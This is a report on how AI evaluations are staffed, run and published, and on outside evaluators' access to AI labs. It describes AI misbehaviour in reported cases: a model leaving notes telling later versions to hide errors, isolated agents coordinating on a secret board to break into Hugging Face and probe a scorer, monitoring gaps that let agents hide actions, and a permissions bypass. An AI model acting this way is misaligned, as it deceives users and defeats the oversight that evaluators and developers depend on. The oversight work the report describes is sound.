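When UK AISI advertised for its Science of Evaluation team in August 2025, it particularly valued the ability to find flaws in experimental designs and welcomed a background in psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. METR's advert for evaluation execution lists three required skills: software engineering, speed and attention to detail. The engineer should be able to find a fault in an unfamiliar system from its logs, identify the fraction of the work that will produce most of the benefit, and spot bugs while reading transcripts. An understanding of research and good intuitions about which analyses are worth running are optional.

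UK AISI's advert emphasises science and METR's emphasises getting things done, but the two are for different jobs. When METR advertises for researchers, its priorities are much closer to UK AISI's. Its March 2026 advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* asks for people who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations" and can write great papers. A narrowly focused researcher at METR would do little software engineering.

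Suppose a new model scores ten points lower than its predecessor on a set of hacking tasks. A good evaluation engineer would check the logs and might find that a third of the sandboxes had run out of memory. A good methods researcher might point out that the comparison would have been unfair even without the crashes, because the team had tuned the scaffold on the older model. The team needs to find both problems before it publishes, and the skills are different enough that one person may not have both.

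UK AISI made a similar distinction within a single advert in June 2026, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team that studies how models recognise tests and obscure their reasoning. Scientists design the experiments, analyse the results and write the reports, and have to be able to "poke holes in safety claims". Engineers build the systems that let everyone work faster, which requires them to write production-quality code and understand what researchers need. The institute would also consider candidates between the two, and asked applicants which role they leaned towards.

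Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer*, a 2026 advert for its evaluations team, is unusual in asking for no formal background or industry experience, and it welcomes self-taught candidates. Apollo still wants strong software engineers who can find patterns in thousands of transcripts, explain them to people without technical training, and keep fixing whatever slows the team's work. It also wants people who use AI constantly and know when not to.

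The other employers are more flexible than their lists of requirements suggest. METR and UK AISI both encourage people to apply even if they aren't sure they fit. For the June 2026 role, UK AISI wanted a record of relevant, high-quality work, but accepted blog posts as well as academic papers. METR's requirement of eight years of cloud experience is one of the few firm minimums.

### Which skill is scarcest?

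People in AI evaluation disagree about what holds the field back. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2026) argue that the field has many results but comparatively little theory about how to produce and interpret them. New benchmarks appear faster than anyone can work out what they measure. If the lack of theory is the main problem, the field most needs people who understand statistics and measurement.

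In its evaluation execution advert, METR instead says that many of its most ambitious plans depend on running far more evaluations than it has in the past. Its tests already inform important decisions, but METR can't yet run them at the scale, reliability and speed that a formal place in regulation would require. More engineers would help, and in March METR was hiring mainly for this work.

Biology shows most clearly why evaluators need domain knowledge. UK AISI asked its biologist to identify the limitations of public benchmarks and cases where people read too much or too little into a result. Someone who knows only statistics could correctly calculate the uncertainty around a protein-design score without realising that the proteins would fall apart in a test tube.

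There is evidence for all three views. The undersized standard errors that Messing found were a statistical mistake. Better engineering could have prevented the configuration error that let Anthropic's models reach the live internet. Finding many of the faults in benchmarks took only a careful reader who knew the subject. But domain expertise isn't enough either, since many errors in FrontierMath survived expert review.

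Pay is weak evidence of which people are hardest to hire. METR's lowest advertised salary for forensics is 41% higher than its lowest for evaluation execution, perhaps because few people have investigated a major security breach, and those who have can earn a great deal elsewhere. UK AISI uses the same pay scale for all its technical jobs, so its salaries don't indicate which skills are hardest for it to recruit.

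An employer's other requirements can also reduce the number of eligible people with a given skill. UK AISI's biologist needs Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance that typically requires around ten years' residence in the UK. Few people know protein design, machine learning and biosecurity, and the residence requirement excludes many of them.

Programming is the most widely required skill. Penetration testers, biologists and behavioural scientists all need to write code as well as know their own subject, and an expert who can't program will depend on a colleague for every change to a task. Programming isn't the scarcest skill, though, because far more people can write Python than can design a realistic attack on a company's network.

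### Pay

The table gives the advertised salary for each kind of job. METR's figures don't include its pension contributions and other benefits.

| Job | Employer | Date of advert | Annual pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation execution | METR | March 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Cloud infrastructure engineer | METR | March 2026 | $286,000–$429,000 |
| Forensic investigator | METR | About August 2026 | $402,000–$579,000 |
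| Evaluations engineer | Apollo Research | Closed January 2026 | £100,000–£200,000 |
| Technical jobs, full scale | UK AISI | Closed September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Behavioural research assistant | UK AISI | Closed June 2026 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| Campaign manager | UK AISI | January 2026 | £44,195–£48,620 |

Apollo converts its salary range to about $135,000 to $270,000, so its highest advertised salary is below METR's lowest, although Apollo also offers equity. At the same exchange rate, UK AISI's top salary is about $196,000. METR says its base salaries are competitive with top AI companies' salaries, and part of the gap reflects what technical staff earn near San Francisco.

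METR's *(Senior) RE/RS* offered researchers $257,795 to $450,885 in November 2025. By March 2026, both ends of the range for the merged post were about 11% higher, and METR was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated maximum. The comparison is approximate because the merged post covered more kinds of work.

UK AISI pays technical staff a civil service base salary and a "technical allowance". Total pay stayed the same from late 2025 to September 2026, but the split between the two changed. At the top level, the base salary rose from £68,770 to £74,605 and the allowance fell by the same amount. The institute's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, so it rose from about £19,900 to £21,600.

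These wide ranges can mislead applicants. UK AISI listed its full pay scale in the June 2026 advert for scientists and engineers, but expected to hire at £85,000–£95,000, or possibly £105,000–£115,000 for an exceptional candidate. The biggest pay gap at the institute is between technical and other staff. The campaign manager is on an ordinary civil service pay range, where new entrants normally start at the bottom, while the technical programme manager earns at least £65,000.

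### Work tests and trials

METR judges candidates mainly by work tests, which are samples of the job. METR's *Careers* page, as of November 2026, lists a coding screen, one or more take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. Not every candidate goes through every stage. METR pays for the tests and the trial where visa rules allow. Its trials used to be longer. In a general call for applicants from January 2023, METR said it would ideally have people work for one to four weeks before it decided.

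Apollo's candidates have a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews, and a final interview with the chief executive. The technical interviews resemble the job, and Apollo doesn't set the general programming puzzles that many technology companies use.

According to UK AISI's *Careers*, the institute gives technical applicants one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. It adapts the assessment to the job. Applicants for the biologist role take a home test of applied subject knowledge, while the test for programme managers covers judgement about how to run a project. Both groups then discuss their answers with a member of staff who does similar work. Applicants for campaign manager go through a more traditional civil service process, with a 500-word personal statement and a 90-minute interview that includes a scenario they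 have seen in advance.

Work tests suit a young field in which good candidates may come from physics, psychology or a security company, or may be self-taught. But an afternoon's test, like a short benchmark, doesn't measure sustained performance. It can show that someone writes clean code and notices an odd result, but not that they will still be reading transcripts carefully in the second week of a campaign. A month's trial would be more informative, but many people with jobs or children couldn't take part, so the employer might have a weaker set of candidates to choose from.

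### How people learn the work

Until recently, anyone studying AI measurement had to draw on separate work in psychology, statistics and computer science. Truong and Koyejo's textbook, updated in June 2026, brings much of this work together. They treat evaluation as inference, in which the evaluator estimates a hidden property of a system from its observed answers. Readers need basic statistics, linear algebra and machine learning. The book comes with code, data and ten projects for a Stanford course.

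Everyone starts with validity, the available data, and the statistical models that connect answers to abilities. Readers who want to build evaluations then study estimation, reliability, efficient design, and when results carry over to new conditions. Those more interested in governance study adversarial testing and the incentives around benchmarks, such as how companies exploit benchmarks and how rules could discourage that.

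The chapter on reliability covers biases that consistency checks miss. For example, a language-model grader that always prefers the first of two answers will look perfectly reliable.

The textbook can't prepare someone for the whole job. It lists agent evaluation among the field's open challenges, yet METR and Apollo spend much of their time testing agents. Evaluators also need to work out why a sandbox has crashed, which a chapter on item response theory doesn't teach.

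Apollo therefore recommends that applicants practise, pointing them to its starter guide and suggesting that they build an evaluation of an AI agent in Inspect. Since Inspect and many evaluations are open source, a beginner could take a small capture-the-flag task, run a cheap model on it 20 times, read every transcript and calculate a confidence interval for the success rate. This would involve most of the steps in a professional evaluation and produce work to show an employer.

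Fellowships and courses offer more guidance. UK AISI says MATS, an AI safety mentorship programme, is a useful signal in applications for research scientist posts but not a requirement. Other options include ARENA and the International Programme on AI Evaluation.

### Which tasks AI systems now do

AI systems already do part of this work. Apollo uses automation to build, run and analyse its evaluations, and expects its engineers to redesign the process as agents improve. METR's forensic investigators deal with incidents involving tens of thousands of actions, often too many to read by hand. They build systems in which language models sort through the transcripts, group similar behaviour and flag possible deception.

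UK AISI required both scientists and engineers applying for its June 2026 posts to be able to build and supervise AI agents while checking the quality of the agents' work. That checking takes skill because language models make mistakes that look like competent work, such as the false quotations in Caban's review.

People still make most of the judgments about what to test and whether a result is right. A researcher had the final say in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, and when models designed evaluations for METR, the evaluations weren't useful.

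If models keep improving faster at coding than at this kind of judgment, employers will probably come to value research skill more and programming less. METR's 2026 advert for evaluation execution doesn't yet reflect this shift, since a strong engineer with little research experience meets its requirements. But an engineer who hands most of the coding to agents will spend more time reviewing the agents' work, so attention to detail, the third requirement on METR's list, may stay important for longer than the first.

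## How evaluation teams are organised and how a testing campaign runs

An engineer might notice crashed sandboxes and a researcher might notice an unfair comparison, but they can help each other only if they work on the same test early enough to change it. Some organisations group staff by the risk they study, while others group them by research question or make one engineer responsible for a whole testing campaign.

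### Dividing the work

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so it can afford a team for each major risk. *Our Research Agenda*, which it published in May 2025, lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Staff in each area do most of the work of turning a threat into a measurement. In cyber misuse, for example, they worked with government security experts to identify scenarios in which AI could cause serious harm. They then defined the abilities a model would need and built more than 80 automated evaluations.

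Two groups supported all the risk areas. Capabilities Post-Training worked on elicitation, and Science of Evaluations worked on methods. Science of Evaluations stress-tested the claims, analyses and experimental designs behind the institute's results, built tools for other teams, and ran experiments to test whether common evaluation practices are sound.

The stress-testing is a kind of internal audit. Suppose the cyber team writes in a draft report that a new model is twice as good as its predecessor at taking over networks, because it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the predecessor succeeded in 3 of 10. An auditor would point out that ten attempts per model are too few to support the claim. The team would have to weaken the claim or run more attempts.

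The institute has since rearranged its teams. By mid-2026, the Effective Altruism job board listed a single Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. The Chem-Bio team had several technical workstreams and its own strategy and delivery staff, according to UK AISI's *Research Scientist* advert of October 2025. In May 2026, UK AISI was adding a group of engineers to that team to run the platform shared by its research projects. The institute also has central engineers, who released parts of its research software in June.

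It is less clear whether an independent group still audits each report. UK AISI released two methods tools, optstop and Transect, in the second half of 2026, so research on methods continues. But it published its July report on cheating under its Red Team's name, which suggests that other teams now do some of this work too.

In March 2026, METR divided its researchers into three streams by the question they studied. Capabilities measures what models can do, Monitorability studies whether they could misbehave despite monitoring, and Alignment/Propensity studies whether they would. All three contribute to one argument, because a model that could sabotage its developer's research is less worrying if monitors would reliably catch it or if it is very unlikely to try. METR was still looking for someone to lead the propensity stream, so that part of the argument probably had the fewest people working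 on it. Running evaluations is a separate job at METR, which lets researchers develop new methods without stopping for every model release.

At Apollo Research, evaluations engineers "run and own" campaigns, build the infrastructure and automate the process. When one person is responsible throughout, there is less risk that two teams will each leave a problem to the other. But someone who has spent weeks getting a test to work may be slow to doubt the result, so an outside check is especially useful.

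Evaluators at an AI developer can work alongside the people who act on the results. OpenAI advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* on its Intelligence and Investigations team, which identifies abuse of the company's products and tries to limit it. The specialist helps plan biology tests, guides internal and external testers, and turns findings into clear outcomes. An outside evaluator could report a weakness but would depend on the company to fix it.

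By the end of September 2026, the US government's CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It lists six small teams, some organised by risk and others by function. Cyber, Chem/Bio and Agent Security each cover a type of risk. Frontier Assessment tests general capabilities and builds infrastructure for large evaluations at short notice, and Partnerships manages agreements with developers. Applied Systems checks whether benchmarks are valid, but it also runs field tests and uplift studies, so no team works only on checking methods.

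The centre would struggle to afford a separate audit team. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also lost staff and had no permanent leader in November. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

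### A campaign from access to publication

A campaign begins with an agreement on access. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Outside evaluators often get only the interface that ordinary developers use, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "black-box" access. The paper also describes deeper access, to training details, source code and logs.

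The team then chooses its tests, most of which it needs to have built already, because it won't have time to write and check many new tasks once the model arrives. UK AISI uses quick automated tests for a general picture, but has found that they often miss the upper limit of a model's abilities. Experts in cybersecurity and AI therefore also work with the model by hand, which the institute calls "expert probing". They estimate how much the model can do and how little human help it needs to complete a task.

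The first run may use an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before the developer has finished work on it. This run shows whether the scaffold works with the new model, but the final version may score differently. UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones came from two versions of the model, so a report that gave only the name "Mythos Preview" would leave it unclear which version produced a result.

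The team then debugs the setup. Suppose 12 of 60 trial runs end within a minute. The logs show that the connection failed in nine of them and the model refused in three. An engineer fixes the connection, and the team decides how to treat refusals. The setup should then stay the same for all the main runs, because if someone improves the prompt halfway through, the early and late results will measure different things.

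In the main runs, the team repeats tasks to measure how reliably the model succeeds. It should spend most of its budget on tasks where the result is uncertain and affects a decision. If a government wants to know whether the model can take over a network, ten more attempts at the network are more useful than ten more at a puzzle the model always solves.

Someone should start reading transcripts on the first day of the main runs, while there is still time to repeat any faulty runs. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way.

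Once a team has a draft result, someone who didn't run the test should try to find fault with it. They might ask whether the older model had the same token budget, whether the result depends on two unusually easy tasks, or whether a simple change to the scaffold would raise the score. An internal audit is most useful at this point, although some objections will come too late to act on.

The developer then comments on the draft. It can correct mistakes that outsiders couldn't have spotted and supply missing facts, as Anthropic did when it told METR that it hadn't trained on METR's public tasks. It may also press for a gentler conclusion, so evaluators should record what they changed and why. The developer can also use the findings to improve the model's protections. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's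 for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

Some results never reach the public. UK AISI withholds some methods because they are sensitive. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. In June, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

### What a deadline costs

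Outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before a model's launch, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists time constraints among the obstacles to thorough assessment. Suppose a team has 15 working days and can run ten attempts at a simulated network each day. The table shows how its plan might change if a fault takes two extra days to fix.

| Work | Planned days | Days after the fault |
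| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting the model and debugging | 4 | 6 |
| Tuning prompts and tools | 3 | 3 |
| Main runs | 3 | 1 |
| Reading transcripts and analysis | 3 | 3 |
| Internal challenge and developer comments | 2 | 2 |

The team now has time for 10 attempts instead of 30. If the model fails every time, the highest plausible success rate is 26% instead of about 10%.

The team could instead keep all three days of main runs and cut the tuning from three days to one. It would still report a bound of 10%, but for a model performing below its full ability. This shortcut is more dangerous because poor elicitation lowers the score without affecting the confidence interval much, whereas a smaller sample widens the interval. A report should therefore state how long the team spent on elicitation and whether the score was still rising when the tuning ended.

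Pre-release evaluations can be small. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five capability tasks, while the time horizon suite has 228. The deadline may not have been the main reason for using so few, since the suite was already too easy for leading models. But the test had the same limitations as a rushed one. Five tasks are too few to show much about how performance varies from task to task, and the model might have done better on one of them, the NanoGPT speedrun, with a larger budget.

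Organisations can save time by preparing between campaigns. UK AISI's elicitation specialists develop general-purpose agents and techniques during these periods, then adapt them to each new model during what the institute calls "time-bound pre-deployment testing". A new model may still need a technique that nobody has tried.

### What a report should contain

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice, selected from 748 candidates. It sorts the 730 recommendations extracted from them into five categories.

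| Category | What evaluators should document |
| --- | --- |
| Design | The goal, the construct, evidence of validity and how they developed the tasks |
| Before execution | The scoring rule, pilot results, hold-out tasks, and checks for contamination and evaluation awareness |
| Execution | Settings, logs and any changes during the runs |
| Lifecycle | Access to the data, later use and maintenance |
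| Reporting and publication | The results, the process and what others need to replicate the work |

They also built an online tool that collects published results, shows what information is missing and can trace a headline score to its source. For instance, the score of 0.994 claimed for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is for a subset called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

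The tool covers about 100,000 results from 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, most often the token limit or the temperature. Results from tests of agents never included the plan or the limits on the run. The median benchmark had information in only about three of 28 fields (10.7%).

These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. The tool takes many results from leaderboards and databases, which may leave out settings that the original report included. It fills in many of the fields from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore had none, and its low score partly reflects gaps in the tool's sources.

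Few results have been independently confirmed. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of them. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling error. On a 100-item benchmark, two careful teams could easily differ by five points by chance.

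Even with better documentation, readers would need the data for each test item to check the analysis. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* therefore calls on evaluators to publish each item, the exact test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. It stores the original item separately from the version the model received, so readers can check whether a change in wording might explain a difference in scores. With this data, they can also compare models item by item, group related items and recalculate a score without faulty items.

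Publishing the items could contaminate future tests. The researchers reply that evaluators can keep some items back, restrict access to approved people or wait for a fixed period. They add that evaluators already have the responses, so they wouldn't need to run anything again. Evaluators would still have to convert and check the files, and someone would have to maintain the archive.

Some safety evaluation tasks and transcripts could help an attacker if published. Evaluators could instead publish the result of every run, with code numbers identifying the task and its group of related tasks. Outsiders could then recalculate the confidence intervals and compare models task by task, but a reviewer with access to the secret material would have to check whether the tasks were realistic and the grader was fair.

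Governments have begun to write shared guidance. Early in 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, for public comment. NIST linked the draft to an emerging consensus in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union (CADE, *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025 (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

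In February 2026, the network reported growing agreement on the core principles of evaluation. According to UK AISI, the network's members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but they did not agree on how. This is hard because the same model can be part of many systems, and each may need its own test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different scaffolds.

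In July, after a meeting in Seoul, the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance starts with defining the objective and choosing evaluations that suit it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance covers repeatable tests in which no person scores the individual items. It is mainly for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Expert probing and uplift studies, which depend on people, need other guidance. METR has contributed to two further standards, STREAM and AEF-1.

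### Who should check the methods?

A central methods team can apply the same rules to every report. If the cyber team counts runs with cheating as failures and the biology team discards them, a central reviewer is likely to notice. The team can also build a tool once for everyone, and its members have less reason to want a particular result. Its main weakness is that reviewers may first see a study when it is nearly finished, when they can ask for a wider confidence interval but can't fix tasks that measure the wrong thing.

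A methodologist within a domain team can raise such problems while colleagues are still designing the tasks. The methodologist also learns enough about the subject to notice when a high score means little. But they share the team's deadline and usually its manager. They may also be the only person on the team who understands the statistics, in which case nobody checks their work.

Methods specialists make mistakes too, such as the mismatched comparison of error bars in the HiBayES paper. A biologist or a hacker would probably not have caught the error, but another statistician could have.

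A large institute probably does best when methodologists in the domain teams help design each study and someone outside the team approves its claims. A small organisation could get some of the same benefit by having its cyber and biology teams review each other's plans and drafts. In either case, the reviewer should see the plan before the first run and have the authority to delay the report. Otherwise, an objection raised two days before a model's release will probably lead to an extra caveat instead of another week of testing.

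## Access, funding and independence of outside evaluators

Outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, which limits the claims they can support. In 2026, some of them began working inside AI companies, where they could read training records and talk to staff. They had to negotiate what they could see and publish, and they disagreed with the companies about how much access was enough.

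### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

Suppose a developer says that its new model doesn't hide mistakes from users. Evaluators with only the public interface can give the model tasks it will probably get wrong and check whether its answers disclose the mistakes. If they do in all of 300 runs, the model probably hides mistakes in fewer than about 1% of runs like these. But the evaluators can't tell whether it disclosed its mistakes only because it recognised a test.

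A model's raw reasoning sometimes shows that it recognises it is being tested. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model without its usual guardrails, and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. Because models can also recognise tests without mentioning it in their reasoning, Apollo Research argues that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them inspect and alter the calculations inside the model. Evaluators could try to suppress the model's recognition of the test, then see whether it starts hiding mistakes.

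Earlier checkpoints can show how a behaviour developed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tested only the finished model could easily miss this. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research says that evaluators need access to material such as training data and logs to find out whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. If the developer did, a good score would have the same weakness as the coached test scores that Cronbach and Meehl described.

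Other safety claims concern the company rather than the model. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a company's monitoring covers every place it uses a model. It adds that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before the model's release. Evaluators can't check either by questioning the model. They need to read logs and talk to employees, who may know, for instance, that one research group runs its agents outside the monitoring system.

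Evaluators also need access at the right time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Readers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own claim that the fix worked.

Less access can be enough for a narrower question. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b, it tried to train a copy to be dangerous, to find out what a malicious user could achieve. In a deliberately narrow review of the method behind those experiments, METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "AI Assurance Levels" to help readers tell such reviews from deeper ones. It is the founding framework of AVERI, an organisation led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight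 and Governance* (2026).

Evaluators also need to keep their test items secret, because a developer that sees the items could train on them. MINT Lab describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests run by governments.

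### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In August 2026, two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR studied records of what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

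At 30 seconds per item, the three researchers would have needed 24 eight-hour days to read all 70,000 items between them. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A program can count messages reliably, but working out the agents' motive requires interpreting their reasoning, so the finding about motive is less certain than the counts.

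For their investigation, METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's invitation and on OpenAI staff who could explain the systems, whereas air crash investigators usually have a legal right to the evidence. One of the OpenAI staff was Tomek Korbak, the company's technical contact for the investigation, whom it later dismissed.

METR and Redwood took part in a separate review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the review ran from 21 July to 11 August, and each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on company devices that never left the building.

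The two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities in its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

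### The embedded arrangements

Anthropic was the first to pledge to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. It has arrangements with METR and Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would match the pledge. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

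| Evaluator | What it is assessing | Main access | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
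| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety documents | One report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

Apollo is sending six people for four months to study subversion, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable.

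OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad. Apollo can publish something an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but the logs Apollo can see don't cover that week and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

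METR's assessment covers one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes OpenAI's terms, METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

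Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which the nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December. OpenAI has to approve each of them and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

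Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If an OpenAI test misses deception in that model but catches it in released ones, only the board committee, not the public, will find out. Apollo's warnings about risks before release are about these internal models.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

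These terms give evaluators more freedom to explain redactions than those of the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring. The terms for METR's test of Sol were stricter still, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. A developer can protect its secrets and still let readers know whether redactions matter. METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where noted.

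### Altman's promise of "employee-like access"

OpenAI says it is giving outside evaluators deep access, and Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, wrote that they would use some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company connected the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety.

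OpenAI has a legitimate interest in some limits on outside evaluators. AI companies worry that evaluators could take commercial secrets to rivals, and an outsider who did so might not face the same consequences as an employee. Evaluators can also find vulnerabilities that would be dangerous to publish before they are fixed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before findings are published.

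The evaluators don't claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its terms are "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, but also said the terms don't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, think these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

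Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, notes that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She also thinks evaluators need to interview employees freely, because employees can tell them what the evaluators have missed. In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's current assessment is less extensive than what METR proposed.

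Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed were harsher. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing only works if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni said he had watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

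Korbak and Balesni watched the negotiations, and the published terms support their main point, though as former employees they may resent OpenAI. thezvi reports that the ostensible reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, its remaining staff may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

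Korbak's objection concerns the purpose of embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as ways to confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. For that purpose, it makes sense to agree on a claim and provide the relevant records. Employee-like access is for finding problems that nobody has thought to make a claim about. For example, until July, an evaluator with a list of agreed claims might not have asked whether isolated agents had set up their own message board.

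The agreed scope can also affect a result more than the amount of evidence does. Suppose a company's models misbehaved 20 times in a year of internal use. Evaluators who saw a random tenth of the records would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one case. If the company chose which model and which months to share, the evaluators might find none, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

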